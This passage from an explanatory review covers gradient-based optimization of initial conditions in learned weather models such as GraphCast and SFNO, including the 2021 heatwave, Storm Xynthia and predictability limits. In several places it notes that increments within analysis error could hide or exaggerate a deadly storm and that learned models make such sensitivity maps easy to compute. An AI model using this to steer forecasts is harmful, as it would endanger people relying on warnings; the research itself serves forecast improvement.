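| Humidity | 0.26 g/kg | Heat released if this much vapour condenses: enough to warm the air by about 0.65 K |
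| Height of a pressure surface | 40.5 m | Rise of the 500 hPa surface if all the air between 1,000 and 500 hPa warms by 0.81 K: about 16 m |

The temperature changes are well within the uncertainty of the analysis. Even a change of 0.05 K would reach 6.4 K in a week if it doubled every day.

The humidity figure is less certain, because the maximum is 0.26 g/kg in the preprint's table but about 1 g/kg in its text. Condensing 1 g/kg of vapour would warm the air by about 2.5 K, three times the largest temperature change. Because condensation over the Pacific helped to build the ridge, moisture would be a much more important part of the correction if the higher figure is right.

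The largest height change, 40.5 m, is substantial. The height of a pressure surface depends on the pressure at the ground and the temperature of the air in between, since air expands as it warms. To raise a pressure surface by 40.5 m through warming alone, all the air from the ground to about 180 hPa, an altitude of roughly 12 km, would have to warm by 0.81 K, the largest temperature change. Without any warming, the pressure at sea level would have to rise by about 5 hPa. GraphCast takes height, temperature and surface pressure as separate inputs, and no term in the loss keeps them consistent. Some of the height change may therefore be physically impossible given the other inputs, even though GraphCast can still produce a forecast from it. Learned models are also especially sensitive to height, as Vonich and Hakim point out in their 2026 study of other dates.

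Except at the height maximum, the original and optimized initial conditions differ by about as much as two honest estimates of the same atmosphere might. Yet the original conditions lead to a forecast of a trough, while the optimized ones lead to a forecast of a record heatwave. Subtracting the change from the optimized state would restore ERA5 and remove a correct warning of the heatwave from the forecast. Vonich and Hakim were trying to improve the forecast, but their result also shows that a change of this size can hide a deadly event.

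### Large-scale and fine-scale changes

The optimization can adjust every grid point separately, so the improvement could have come from a small-scale pattern unlike any real analysis error. Vonich and Hakim tested this by smoothing the changes and rerunning the forecast.

The researchers treated each field of changes as a sum of waves around the globe and removed the short ones. One version kept waves of 6 degrees or longer. Since a single crest or dip is half a wave, the finest detail in this version was about 3 degrees across, or 330 km. The other version kept only waves of 12 degrees or longer, so its finest detail was about 6 degrees across, or 670 km. The first version describes each field with 3,721 numbers and the second with 961, compared with 65,160 values on the original grid.

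The smoothed changes improved the forecast by a similar amount, so most of the benefit came from changes hundreds of kilometres across or more. This fits the meteorology, because the storms and the jet stream that led to the heatwave were also large. The optimization also adjusted far more numbers than necessary, since a correction with under 2% as many improved the forecast nearly as much.

GraphCast has a coarse grid and damps fine detail, so small-scale changes had little chance to matter, and the test does not show that small-scale weather is unimportant in the real atmosphere. A smooth change also may not be a correction of the analysis, since a model with a large-scale fault would need a large-scale change to compensate for it. Broad analysis errors should in fact be easier for a forecasting centre to avoid than narrow ones, because more observations fall within the affected area.

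### The same changes in Pangu-Weather

Vonich and Hakim tested whether the changes were specific to GraphCast by running Pangu-Weather from the optimized initial condition. If the changes only compensated for GraphCast's own faults, they should barely improve a different model's forecast. Pangu-Weather has fewer inputs than GraphCast, so it could use only part of the correction, but its ten-day forecast improved by about as much as GraphCast's. In the published version, Vonich and Hakim concluded that model error was "an unimportant part of the perturbations". On this reading, the optimization mainly corrected errors in ERA5.

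One forecast and one other model are limited evidence for that conclusion. Pangu-Weather was also trained on ERA5, so the two models may share some flaws, and a change to the initial conditions that compensates for a shared flaw would improve both forecasts.

Miyawaki and colleagues repeated the test with all eight of their learned models, starting each from Vonich and Hakim's initial condition and also from the successful member of the enlarged ECMWF ensemble. Forecast accuracy varied widely between models, whereas a starting state that was simply closer to the real atmosphere should have helped most of them. They also ran 1,000-member ensembles in NeuralGCM and found that more than one initial condition led to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that these initial conditions may work because they cancel out model error, rather than because they are closer to the truth.

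The variation between models is the stronger evidence. The atmosphere had only one true state on 20 June, so the successful initial conditions cannot all be exactly right. But they could all be close to that state and differ mainly in patterns that die out during the forecast, in which case finding several would not be surprising.

Vonich and Hakim have since revised their view. They tested many more dates and found that optimization improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts much less than GraphCast's. They now write that the changes to the initial conditions compensate for both analysis error and model error.

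### The limit of about 23 days

Vonich and Hakim also tested how far ahead an optimized initial condition could improve a forecast. In a separate run with a longer optimization window, the improvement over the control fell to zero after about 22.5 days, rounded to 23 in the published abstract.

The improvement in the run started on 1 June ended around 23 June, two days before the heatwave began, so it does not show that the method could have predicted the heatwave 23 days in advance. The longest successful forecast of the heatwave itself in this study is the ten-day one from 20 June.

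In 2024, Vonich and Hakim interpreted the result as a limit on the predictability of the atmosphere, at the upper end of recent estimates. They defined the limit as how long a change to the initial condition can still reduce the error of one forecast when the outcome is already known. Most studies instead measure how long two nearly identical starting states take to become as different as two unrelated days. Vonich and Hakim's limit depends on the model and on how well the optimization works, as well as on the atmosphere.

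In this case, the computation itself may have set the limit. The run did not use the gradually lengthening window, which came later, and low numerical precision may also have limited the result. Vonich and Hakim have since used that window and 64-bit numbers to improve forecasts for other dates at lead times beyond 30 days.

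## What did the storm Xynthia study change, and how did it compare with a physics-based model?

Vonich and Hakim's heatwave experiment pulled a forecast towards weather that had already happened. For Xynthia, a storm that struck western Europe in February 2010, Baño-Medina and colleagues instead changed the initial conditions to make the predicted storm stronger or weaker. To choose the changes, they computed how the predicted wind energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. This calculation needs only a forecast and a target, so it can be done before the outcome is known.

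### The storm and the target

Xynthia formed south of the Azores on 26 February, deepened quickly as it moved north-east, and crossed the French coast around midnight on 27–28 February. Doyle, Amerault and colleagues (2014) had already studied it with a physics-based model in *Initial Condition Sensitivity and Predictability of a Severe Extratropical Cyclone*. They estimated that the storm caused more than 60 deaths and over $4.5 billion in losses. Most of the victims died in France, where a storm surge of just under 2 m arrived at high tide and a sea wall failed. Wind over the Bay of Biscay drove the surge, and both teams chose the energy of that wind as their target.

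Baño-Medina and colleagues used a learned model called the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), which represents weather fields as sums of waves on a sphere. It predicts 73 variables on a quarter-degree grid, six hours at a time, so its initial condition contains about 76 million numbers. The target was the average kinetic energy of the wind in a box from 43 to 48°N and 0 to 6°W:

*K* = ½ Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ² + *v*ᵢ²) / *N*

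Here *u* and *v* are the eastward and northward wind at each grid point, and *N* is the number of points in the box. A steady wind of 20 m/s gives a *K* of 200 m²/s².

The control forecast, which started from ERA5 at noon UTC on 26 February, was good. It brought the storm into the bay with kinetic energy above 200 m²/s² in places, slightly less than in ERA5. The software then used the chain rule to trace the gradient of *K* back through the forecast's six steps, which took a few minutes on a single ordinary processor.

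### From a gradient to a stronger or weaker storm

Baño-Medina and colleagues turned the gradient into an increment, meaning the change actually made to the initial condition, with a formula adapted from the earlier physics-based study:

Δ*x* = *s* × *w* × ∂*K*/∂*x*

The factor *w* is the square of the amount by which a variable changes during the 36-hour forecast, and *s* is 0.4 for every variable. Suppose the temperature at some point changes by 5 K during the forecast, and each extra kelvin there at the start would raise *K* by 0.1 m²/s². The increment is then 0.4 × 25 × 0.1 = 1 K. Using *w* makes variables with different units comparable and allows larger increments for those that vary a lot. The researchers chose *s* to match typical maximum analysis errors of about 1 K and 1 m/s.

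As long as the response is roughly linear, adding this increment has to strengthen the wind. The expected change in *K* is the sum over all inputs of the increment times the gradient:

Δ*K* ≈ Σ Δ*x* × ∂*K*/∂*x* = *s* Σ *w* (∂*K*/∂*x*)²

No term in the last sum can be negative, so millions of small contributions add up without cancelling. Subtracting the increment reverses the sign of each one.

SFNO behaved much as the formula predicts. Adding the increment raised the kinetic energy 36 hours later by up to 70 m²/s² relative to the control forecast, and subtracting it lowered the energy by up to the same amount. Where the control wind is 20 m/s, changes of that size would raise it to about 23 m/s or lower it to about 16 m/s. The differences grew during the forecast and followed the storm's track, while the rest of the map stayed unchanged.

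The near-symmetry suggests that the response was still close to linear after 36 hours, which is why one gradient was enough. Longer forecasts need more than one. Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, recomputed the gradient many times for a five-day GraphCast forecast of Storm Pedro, which hit France and Spain in February 2026. The pattern of the increment changed as they did so because of nonlinear effects.

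### A narrow band of moist air

Xynthia grew on the edge of an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air flowing out of the subtropics. The river was about 6,500 km long and 700 km wide, but a filament inside it mainly determined the storm's strength. Baño-Medina and colleagues put the filament's width at about 40 km, which is approximate because it is less than two SFNO grid cells.

More water vapour in the filament led to stronger winds in the bay, and so did less vapour on either side of it. The winds therefore depended on the contrast between the filament and its surroundings as well as the total amount of moisture. Vapour releases heat when it condenses in rising air, which helps a storm deepen. Temperature had its strongest effect along the filament, while wind mattered most in the troughs to the west and north.

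The increment had to be in the right place. When the researchers moved the whole pattern 20° west, or 20° west and 25° north, it had little effect on the forecast. The sensitive areas also lay further west for longer forecasts, as expected, because the weather there travels from west to east. There would be no particular reason to expect this from a network that had only learned to associate certain inputs with windy days in France.

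### The same storm in COAMPS

In the earlier study, Doyle and colleagues used COAMPS, the US Naval Research Laboratory's regional physics-based model, together with its adjoint. The later study uses the same start time, target region and lead time, and James Doyle and Carolyn Reynolds worked on both. The table lists the main differences.

| | SFNO | COAMPS |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal grid | 0.25°, about 28 km from north to south | 45 km, with a 15 km grid nested inside |
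| Wind energy in the target | Horizontal wind | Horizontal and vertical wind in the lowest 860 m |
| Most influential input | Geopotential | Water vapour |
| Effect of adding the increment | Up to +70 m²/s² locally | +7% kinetic energy in the box |
| Effect of subtracting it | Down to −70 m²/s² locally | About −25% kinetic energy in the box |
| Effect of a misplaced increment | Almost none, 20° further west | Largest wind change 3 m/s instead of 20.6 m/s, 450 km further west |

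The two sets of sensitivity maps look very similar. Both have the long moist filament with drier flanks and an S-shaped area west of Portugal where a stronger wind from the south would strengthen the storm. SFNO's patterns are coarser, even though its grid is finer than the 45 km COAMPS grid used for the maps.

Doyle and colleagues limited their increments to 1 K in temperature, 1 m/s in wind and 1 g/kg in water vapour. After 36 hours, the surface wind differed from the control by as much as 20.6 m/s, whereas an error that doubles once a day would have grown less than threefold. An increment to water vapour alone produced about 75% of the full wind change. When the researchers switched off condensation and other moist processes in the model, the increments ended up with a twentieth of the energy they reached with those processes on.

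The peak wind rose very little, from 33.8 to 34.8 m/s. The increment mainly spread the strong winds over a larger area, so the 20.6 m/s appeared where the control forecast had much calmer air. Doyle and colleagues think nonlinear effects kept the storm from intensifying much further. Nothing comparable stopped it from weakening, so in COAMPS it would have been easier to hide Xynthia than to exaggerate it.

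SFNO's symmetrical response may not contradict this, because the studies measured different things. SFNO's ±70 m²/s² values are extremes at single places, and the extremes in COAMPS were also about equal, at just over 20 m/s in each direction. Only COAMPS's totals for the box were unequal. Even so, the SFNO maps for the two signs are nearly mirror images, so the network may be missing some of what limits the storm in COAMPS.

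### Physics-based forecasts can be steered too

COAMPS contains no neural network, yet changes to its initial conditions within analysis error made the Xynthia it forecast more extensive or much weaker. Doyle and colleagues concluded that, bad as the storm was, it "could have been considerably worse". How easily such a forecast can be steered therefore depends partly on the weather, not just on the type of model. If a storm draws much of its energy from a narrow band of moist air, its forecast will be sensitive to that band in any model that represents the process well.

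The increments were also no bigger than the differences between real analyses. Doyle and colleagues compared the COAMPS analysis with one from the US Navy's global model. Water vapour differed by more than 1 g/kg over large areas, and temperature differed by 2–4 K in some of the areas where the storm was most sensitive. These differences did not have the same pattern as the increment, so they would have had less effect than an increment of the same size, but they partly overlapped the sensitive areas.

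Studies of other forecasts have found similar results. Doyle, Reynolds and Amerault (2019), in *Adjoint Sensitivity Analysis of High-Impact Extratropical Cyclones*, found that a 48-hour forecast of the storm Desmond was highly sensitive to small moist regions on the edge of an atmospheric river, as with Xynthia. Durran, Lloveras and Doyle (2024), in *Can Observation Targeting Be a Wild Goose Chase?*, used an adjoint to find the increment that would best correct large errors two to three days ahead for a cyclone on the US East Coast in November 2018. The increment peaked at about 2 K. The forecast error east of Japan that Isaksen and colleagues corrected is an older example.

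Similar maps are still indirect evidence, because Baño-Medina and colleagues did not run SFNO's increment through COAMPS. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* did that kind of test with other models. It used FuXi to find the most damaging increments for five-day forecasts of 12 tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific, then put the same increments into WRF, a physics-based regional model. The increments altered only temperature and wind, because the researchers did not trust learned models to handle moisture well. They grew rapidly in WRF too, and faster than random changes did, so an attacker could in principle use a learned model to work out how to disturb a physics-based forecast.

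The learned model reduces the effort involved. SFNO needs no hand-written adjoint, its trained network is available for download, and Baño-Medina and colleagues have published their sensitivity maps and forecasts.

The study was meant to help improve forecasts. In a summary of it, the researchers propose using the gradients to choose where research aircraft should take measurements over the ocean, and to generate large ensembles that include more of the extreme possibilities. A map of where a small error would do the most harm is useful for both purposes, but someone who wanted to cause that harm would need the same map.

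### How far the comparison can be trusted

Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison purely qualitative. They judged the maps by eye because the two models differed in their grids, variables and starting data. SFNO started from ERA5 and COAMPS from a US Navy analysis. (The later paper names a different American system, but Doyle and colleagues describe the Navy one in detail.) SFNO represents moisture at each height as relative humidity and COAMPS as the amount of water vapour, so their moisture maps do not show quite the same quantity.

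Doyle and Lloveras report correlations of 0.7 or more between learned and physics-based sensitivities in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. A correlation of 0.7 is good agreement, but it means that one pattern accounts for only about half the variance of the other. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), however, compared gradients from GraphCast and NeuralGCM with those from MPAS-A, an established physics-based model, and found the learned models' gradients partly unphysical.

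Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, which covered 1979–2015. Baño-Medina and colleagues consider this harmless because the storm made up only 0.01% of the training samples and covered 0.06% of the globe. They also argue that a memorized storm should produce unphysical patterns, not coherent ones. This is plausible, but using a storm from after 2015 would have ruled out memorization. None of the 12 cyclones in the FuXi study was in FuXi's training data.

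The more serious doubts concern SFNO's physics. Its forecasts depended far more on geopotential, which measures the height of the pressure surfaces, than on any other input, and the researchers saw the same in two typhoons. COAMPS derives geopotential from other variables, but SFNO receives it as a separate input. Like GraphCast, SFNO can therefore respond to heights that are inconsistent with its other inputs. The standard of 1 K and 1 m/s also sets no limit on what counts as a reasonable change in geopotential.

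The links between variables were weak in the forecast too. Surface pressure and wind are closely connected in a real storm, but SFNO's wind responded strongly to the increment while its surface pressure changed less than COAMPS's. SFNO's wind near the surface also depended partly on conditions high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this and suspect a spurious correlation.

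A model can forecast well and still have faults like these. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on simulations of a two-dimensional fluid heated from below. They compared the networks' gradients with those from an exact adjoint of the simulation, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 an unrelated one. All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. The best forecaster also had the best gradients, with an average score of about 0.8, but the second-best forecaster scored only about 0.3, no better than the worst. A network of the type that SFNO's designers built on scored about 0.5. The simulated fluid is much simpler than the atmosphere, so the scores themselves may not carry over to weather models.

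Chen and colleagues also found that each network's gradient correctly predicted how that network would respond to a small change, even where the gradient was physically wrong. Faulty physics therefore does not protect a learned forecast from being steered. An increment that exploits SFNO's excessive reliance on geopotential would still change SFNO's forecast, although it might do little in COAMPS.

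### Hurricane Ian

Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, computed gradients for a storm at much longer lead times. Their forecast started on 23 September 2022, about when Hurricane Ian formed in the Caribbean, and they examined the errors around the storm 6, 8, 10 and 12 days later. They used their own learned model, ConvCastNet, which has a three-degree grid and takes 12-hour steps.

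Unlike Baño-Medina and colleagues, they took the gradient of the forecast error. The two calculations are closely related. Perkan and colleagues measure the error as the sum of absolute differences |*y* − *f*| between ERA5 and the forecast, and the gradient of each term is

∂|*y* − *f*|/∂**x** = −sign(*y* − *f*) × ∂*f*/∂**x**

Apart from the sign, this is the gradient of the forecast value itself. The true outcome determines only which way to push at each point, so someone who wanted a different forecast could use the same sensitivities with different signs.

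For forecasts of up to eight days, the error depended mostly on the wind a few kilometres above the Caribbean. At 10 and 12 days, the sensitive area extended upstream across the Pacific to Asia and even Europe. The sensitivity to surface temperature spread similarly and was much greater over the sea than over land, as expected for a hurricane. Near the storm, the gradient indicated a stronger westerly wind at 18°N and a weaker one at 22°N, which Perkan and colleagues interpret as a slight southward shift of the jet stream.

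These results are weaker evidence than those for Xynthia. The two latitudes are little more than one grid cell apart, and cells of about 330 km are too large to represent the core of a hurricane. ConvCastNet's forecasts of large-scale weather are useful for only about eight and a half days by a common standard, so the 10- and 12-day gradients come from forecasts that have already lost much of their accuracy. Perkan and colleagues also did not rerun the forecast with the suggested changes. The wind shift should have improved the forecast if it was small enough, but they did not test how large a shift was needed to put Ian on its real track.

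## Does the heatwave result hold for other dates and longer forecasts?

The heatwave result holds for other dates. Vonich and Hakim repeated the optimization for midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020, and it improved all 732 forecasts. On day 10, the loss was on average 86% lower than in the control forecasts. The reductions ranged from 77% to 91%, so the typical error fell by 52% to 70%.

Vonich and Hakim had not expected a perfect record, because some weather is much harder to forecast and every forecasting centre occasionally fails badly. They later got a similar result for 36 dates in 2017, cutting the loss over the whole ten days by an average of 79%. There also seems to be a limit to the improvement, since running the optimization for ten times as many rounds brought no appreciable further gain.

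Xynthia's forecast was sensitive to its initial conditions because the storm depended on a narrow band of moist air. The 2020 results suggest that large-scale forecasts are sensitive on any day of the year. However, all 732 targets were the weather that actually occurred, and a false target may be harder to reach.

### Forecasts a month ahead

Vonich and Hakim used a 14-day window and 32-bit numbers for the 732 start times. They extended the window to 32 days and switched to 64-bit numbers for 61 cases, one for every sixth day of the year.

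The extra digits matter because errors grow. A computer that stores a temperature of 280 K in 32 bits rounds it by up to 0.000015 K. If that error doubles every day, it reaches 1 K after 16 days. Weather beyond that point depends on digits the computer has discarded, so the optimization cannot adjust them. With 64 bits, the rounding error is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ K, which would take 45 days to reach 1 K. The 16-day estimate is rough, because the computer rounds at every step and GraphCast damps most random errors at first, but it is close to the 14 days after which Vonich and Hakim saw diminishing returns.

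The usual score for long forecasts is the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast's departures from normal for the time of year with the real departures. A score of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. By convention, a forecast is useful while its score is above 0.6.

For Z500, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, the optimized forecasts kept a correlation above 0.6 for 27.5 days. Pangu-Weather does so for 9.3 days from ordinary initial conditions, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The optimized forecasts stayed above 0.32 until day 33, and Vonich and Hakim calculate that chance alone would produce a score that high no more than 1% of the time. But a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the weather pattern, so by then the signal is detectable but of little practical use, even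 for Z500, which is GraphCast's best variable.

The limit in the heatwave study was about 23 days. The longer limit here supports the suspicion that computation set the earlier one. Computation may also have set the new limit, because Vonich and Hakim stopped at 32 days when they ran out of memory.

Within the optimization window, the error grew slowly. On day 15, the optimized forecasts were about as accurate as the control forecasts on day 5. Between day 2.5 and day 14, the loss doubled every 5.8 days, so the typical error doubled about every 12 days, whereas random errors in GraphCast double in about one day. Vonich and Hakim warn against treating the slow rate as a property of the atmosphere, because it applies only to the error that the optimization could not remove.

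The error grew faster once the window ended. In the forecasts with a 14-day window, the error after day 14 grew about as fast as it does early in a control forecast. Because these forecasts were still accurate on day 14, they stayed better than the control forecasts until near day 30, when the two sets became equally bad.

### Smoothing and a second reanalysis

A vague forecast can have a lower squared error than a detailed one, so a lower loss does not always mean a better forecast. Suppose the real departures from normal have a typical size of 100 m. The forecast departures are just as large and have a correlation of 0.6 with the real ones. The typical error is then

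√(100² + 100² − 2 × 0.6 × 100 × 100) ≈ 89 m

Halving every forecast departure lowers the error to 81 m, although the forecast contains no new information.

Vonich and Hakim therefore split the error into two parts. The information error measures how far the forecast falls short of or overshoots the real pattern. The noise error measures the part of the forecast unrelated to the real pattern. In the example, halving the departures reduces the noise error from 80 to 40 m but raises the information error from 40 to 70 m.

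Optimization substantially reduced the information error for height, temperature, wind and humidity. Smoothing does not explain the improvement, because the forecasts for most variables varied about as much as ERA5 does. Humidity was smoothed the most. After 25–30 days the forecasts varied too much, which Vonich and Hakim link to GraphCast's known instability in very long runs.

They also repeated the experiment for the first day of each month in 2020, taking both the initial conditions and the target from MERRA-2, NASA's reanalysis. The loss fell by as much as it had with ERA5, or slightly more, so the method does not need a target from ERA5, the reanalysis GraphCast was trained on. However, both reanalyses describe the same real events, so this does not test whether the method can steer a forecast towards false weather.

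### What the increments have in common

The increments were again about as large as ordinary analysis errors. The table summarizes them for four variables.

| Quantity | Size of the average increment | Typical variation between dates | Largest variation at any grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 0.04 K | 0.33 K | 0.68 K |
| Humidity at 700 hPa | 0.02 g/kg | 0.08 g/kg | 0.16 g/kg |
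| West–east wind at 200 hPa | 0.04 m/s | 0.39 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
| Z500 | 0.63 m | 5.0 m | 10.6 m |

The variation is a standard deviation. The first column appears to describe the average of all 732 increments, since individual increments that vary by 0.33 K could hardly have a mean size of 0.04 K. The temperature increments are noticeably larger than in the heatwave study, where half of the values changed by less than 0.05 K. This is probably because the optimization ran for more rounds here.

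The average increment strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which warm, moist air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at high altitude, and sinks over the subtropics, where it dries out the air below. The increment adds warmth, moisture and rising motion to the tropical rain belt, and it dries the subtropics and adds sinking motion there. This pattern moves north and south with the seasons, as the rain belt does.

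Some of this probably corrects a real fault in ERA5. Vonich and Hakim cite weather-balloon measurements indicating that ERA5 underestimates the high-altitude flow away from the equator. But the increments also reflect GraphCast's structure. A map of their variation shows a faint web that matches the mesh the network uses for its calculations.

Vonich and Hakim then added the average increment to all 732 initial conditions. This cut the loss by only 1–2% over 30 days, compared with 86% on day 10 for increments computed separately for each date. Any fault that the average increment corrects therefore accounts for very little of the improvement.

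Increments for neighbouring dates also soon stop resembling each other. Vonich and Hakim correlated the increments at each grid point with those computed 12 hours to 5 days later. For height, temperature and wind, the correlation dropped to about 37% of its initial value in 1 to 1.5 days. At that rate, increments three days apart are almost unrelated. This is partly because weather moves, and an increment tied to a storm would move with it. But movement doesn't fully explain the drop, because ERA5's departures from normal persisted considerably longer.

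Nearly all of the effect is therefore specific to one date. Someone who wanted to steer forecasts regularly could not reuse one increment. They would need each new initial condition and a new calculation, although this takes only about 20 minutes for the ten-day heatwave forecast. Averaging is a crude way to look for a reusable increment, though. Optimizing a single increment against many dates at once would be a stronger test, and Vonich and Hakim do not report one.

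### The two-week limit

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can usefully forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. Jule Charney and colleagues extrapolated this estimate from their 1966 finding that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued on theoretical grounds that a limit exists because errors in small features grow faster than those in large ones and then spread to larger scales.

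In a simplified version of the argument, errors in features of a certain size limit forecasts to 7 days. Removing those errors, so that only features half as large are still wrong, gains 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and so on. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, never exceeds 14 days, however small the remaining errors are. If all errors doubled once a day instead, each halving of the initial error would gain another day and there would be no limit.

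Physics-based models support Lorenz. Selz and Craig ran the German weather model ICON on a 2.5 km grid from several initial conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. Within 12 hours, the squared differences in wind had grown about 100,000-fold, mainly where it was raining. Coarser versions of ICON, which need little enough computing power for long runs, suggested a predictability limit of 12–13 days, though the exact figure depends on how much error a forecaster will tolerate. Vonich and Hakim list other estimates of 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

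Selz and Craig had already given Pangu-Weather the same tiny differences in 2023. The differences grew at the slow rate typical of much larger errors, with no burst of growth, as if a good enough initial condition could make forecasts possible any distance ahead. LMU Munich, where the study originated, concludes that such a model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

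In Selz and Craig's 2026 tests, GraphCast was one of the models in which differences between forecasts grew quickly at first because of numerical noise. Its apparent limit was 15 to 17 days, but the differences were spread evenly over the globe instead of following the rain, and their size depended on the type of processor. The noise probably includes rounding errors like those Vonich and Hakim reduced by using 64-bit numbers. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026) reports that newer models that generate ensembles also have trouble with the rapid early growth.

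The main objection to a 30-day limit based on GraphCast is that the model may lack the process thought to make long forecasts fail. If it does, its long forecasts cannot show that the process is unimportant.

### The reply and its weakness

Vonich and Hakim accept that GraphCast lacks the fast error growth, which was also missing from their own test with random noise. They reply that the optimized forecasts matched the real weather rather than another GraphCast run. If small-scale errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, they argue, no initial condition should have produced a forecast that stayed close to the real atmosphere for 30 days. Small-scale errors may therefore have only a weak influence on large-scale weather, in which case the missing growth would matter little.

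They define the limit only by how long a change to the initial condition can still improve the forecast, so one good initial condition is enough, even if nobody could have identified it in advance.

A simple chaotic system shows why that is a weak test of predictability. The system starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Any error in the starting number also doubles at every step. Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and writes the results as binary digits after the point, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the system starts from that number, it will be in the upper half of its range whenever the coin came up heads and in the lower half for tails. The starting number reproduces all 30 tosses because it has enough digits to store them, but the coin is no more predictable than before.

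GraphCast is much less flexible than this. Its optimized forecasts have to match 128 complete weather maps, using an input only 1.6% as large and only the changes that the network has learned to make. The 30-day result is therefore more impressive than the coin tosses. But an initial condition found by using the known outcome cannot by itself establish that the outcome was predictable.

In *天气预报有望突破2周的预报上限*, the Chinese version of a news story for *Science*, Voosen (2025) reports a related criticism from Selz, who says nothing shows that the adjusted initial conditions are closer to the real atmosphere. They may simply suit GraphCast. Selz also suspects that any disturbance would undo the gain in forecast length. Vonich and Hakim's noise test partly supports this, because differences that double daily would soon spoil a forecast that depends on very fine adjustments.

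Other researchers in the story are more sympathetic. Peter Dueben of ECMWF doubts that small-scale disturbances alone set the limit. James Doyle, who worked on both Xynthia studies, thinks that small errors spread but that the size of their effect is debatable.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a theoretical defence, in which the forecast horizon equals the information in the initial condition divided by the rate at which the forecast loses it. Patterns that lose information half as fast stay predictable for twice as long. On this account, two weeks is the limit for the full state of the atmosphere, and optimization extends the forecast by removing errors from the fastest-growing patterns. The paper predicts similar results from other learned models, but notes that the evidence so far comes only from GraphCast.

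Success in another learned model might not be conclusive either. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, found evidence that differently built models represent the atmosphere in similar ways, so they could all be too predictable for the same reason.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* proposes that the networks learn a smoother system, in which errors grow more slowly, because training data like ERA5 leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The researchers tested this on a set of equations with slow, large variables and fast, small ones. When they trained a network only on the large variables at widely spaced times, its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the equations. It also forecast the large variables better than a network trained on everything. Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Errors grow faster in its 1-hour version,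 which gives useful forecasts for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Slower error growth may thus help learned models forecast well, which makes it a poor guide to how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim reported that they could fit ten days of weather even more closely by leaving the initial condition unchanged and adjusting GraphCast's weights separately for each day. A method this flexible may be fitting one particular stretch of weather instead of correcting real errors, and they write that this casts doubt on their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result. They ask where "meaningful shadowing" (keeping a model's forecast close to the real weather) ends and overfitting begins.

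The dispute matters less for steering forecasts than for atmospheric science. Selz and Craig estimate that the fast growth of small-scale errors dominates only when the initial uncertainty is below about 10% of today's level. The optimized increments are about as large as today's analysis errors, and differences of that size grow at a similar rate in learned and physics-based models. Changes of this size can redirect a forecast within ten days, whether or not the atmosphere is predictable for a month.

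## Do the optimized changes correct the initial state or exploit the model?

The optimized changes partly correct the initial state and partly exploit the model. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also improve when they start from initial conditions optimized for GraphCast, so part of the change probably brings ERA5 closer to the real atmosphere. But they improve much less than GraphCast's do, so most of the change seems to help only GraphCast.

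### Why a better forecast does not prove a better analysis

Meteorologists faced the same question with "key analysis errors", the corrections that researchers in the 1990s traced back from two-day forecast errors with an adjoint model. Isaksen, Fisher and colleagues (2005), in *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations and their interpretation*, computed three versions of these corrections for each day of December 2001 and January 2002. The method looks for a small change that reduces the forecast error, so it needs a rule for how much 1 K of temperature counts against 1 m/s of wind. The versions differed mainly in this rule. One used energy, another the expected error of the background forecast, and the third an estimate of the expected error of the analysis.

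The optimized change can depend on how its size is measured. Suppose a forecast is too low by 2, and adding *a* to the temperature and *b* to the wind raises it by 4*a* + 2*b*. If changes to temperature and wind count equally, the smallest change that corrects the forecast is *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. If the temperature analysis is twice as accurate as the wind analysis, a change to temperature should count for more, and the smallest change becomes *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.5. Both pairs remove the whole error, as do infinitely many others.

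The three sets of real corrections also looked very different. The energy version had fine, wavelike patterns, while the other two were broad and smooth. In one case near Japan, the energy version warmed the air in places where the others cooled it. Yet all three improved forecasts for days 2 to 7 by a similar amount. Isaksen points out in *Realism of Sensitivity Patterns* that there are infinitely many ways to get this improvement.

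Isaksen and colleagues then compared the forecasts with observations from aircraft, satellites, weather balloons, ground stations, buoys and wind-measuring radars. Forecasts from the corrected analyses were further from the observations for about the first 12 hours, and closer only after that. A real correction should bring the forecast closer from the beginning. The differences were small, but with around 100,000 observations an hour for some instruments, most were statistically significant. They were clearest in the American radar data, which mainly cover the heights where the corrections were largest. The early misfit also grew with more iterations.

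They concluded that the detailed structure of the corrections does not represent analysis error. The corrections may still have corrected some real error, mixed with adjustments that only suited the two-day target. The method also relied on a linearized model, which may have distorted the results. Vonich and Hakim's method avoids that problem, but it also treats the model as perfect and runs for hundreds of rounds instead of three.

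### Fitting real observations

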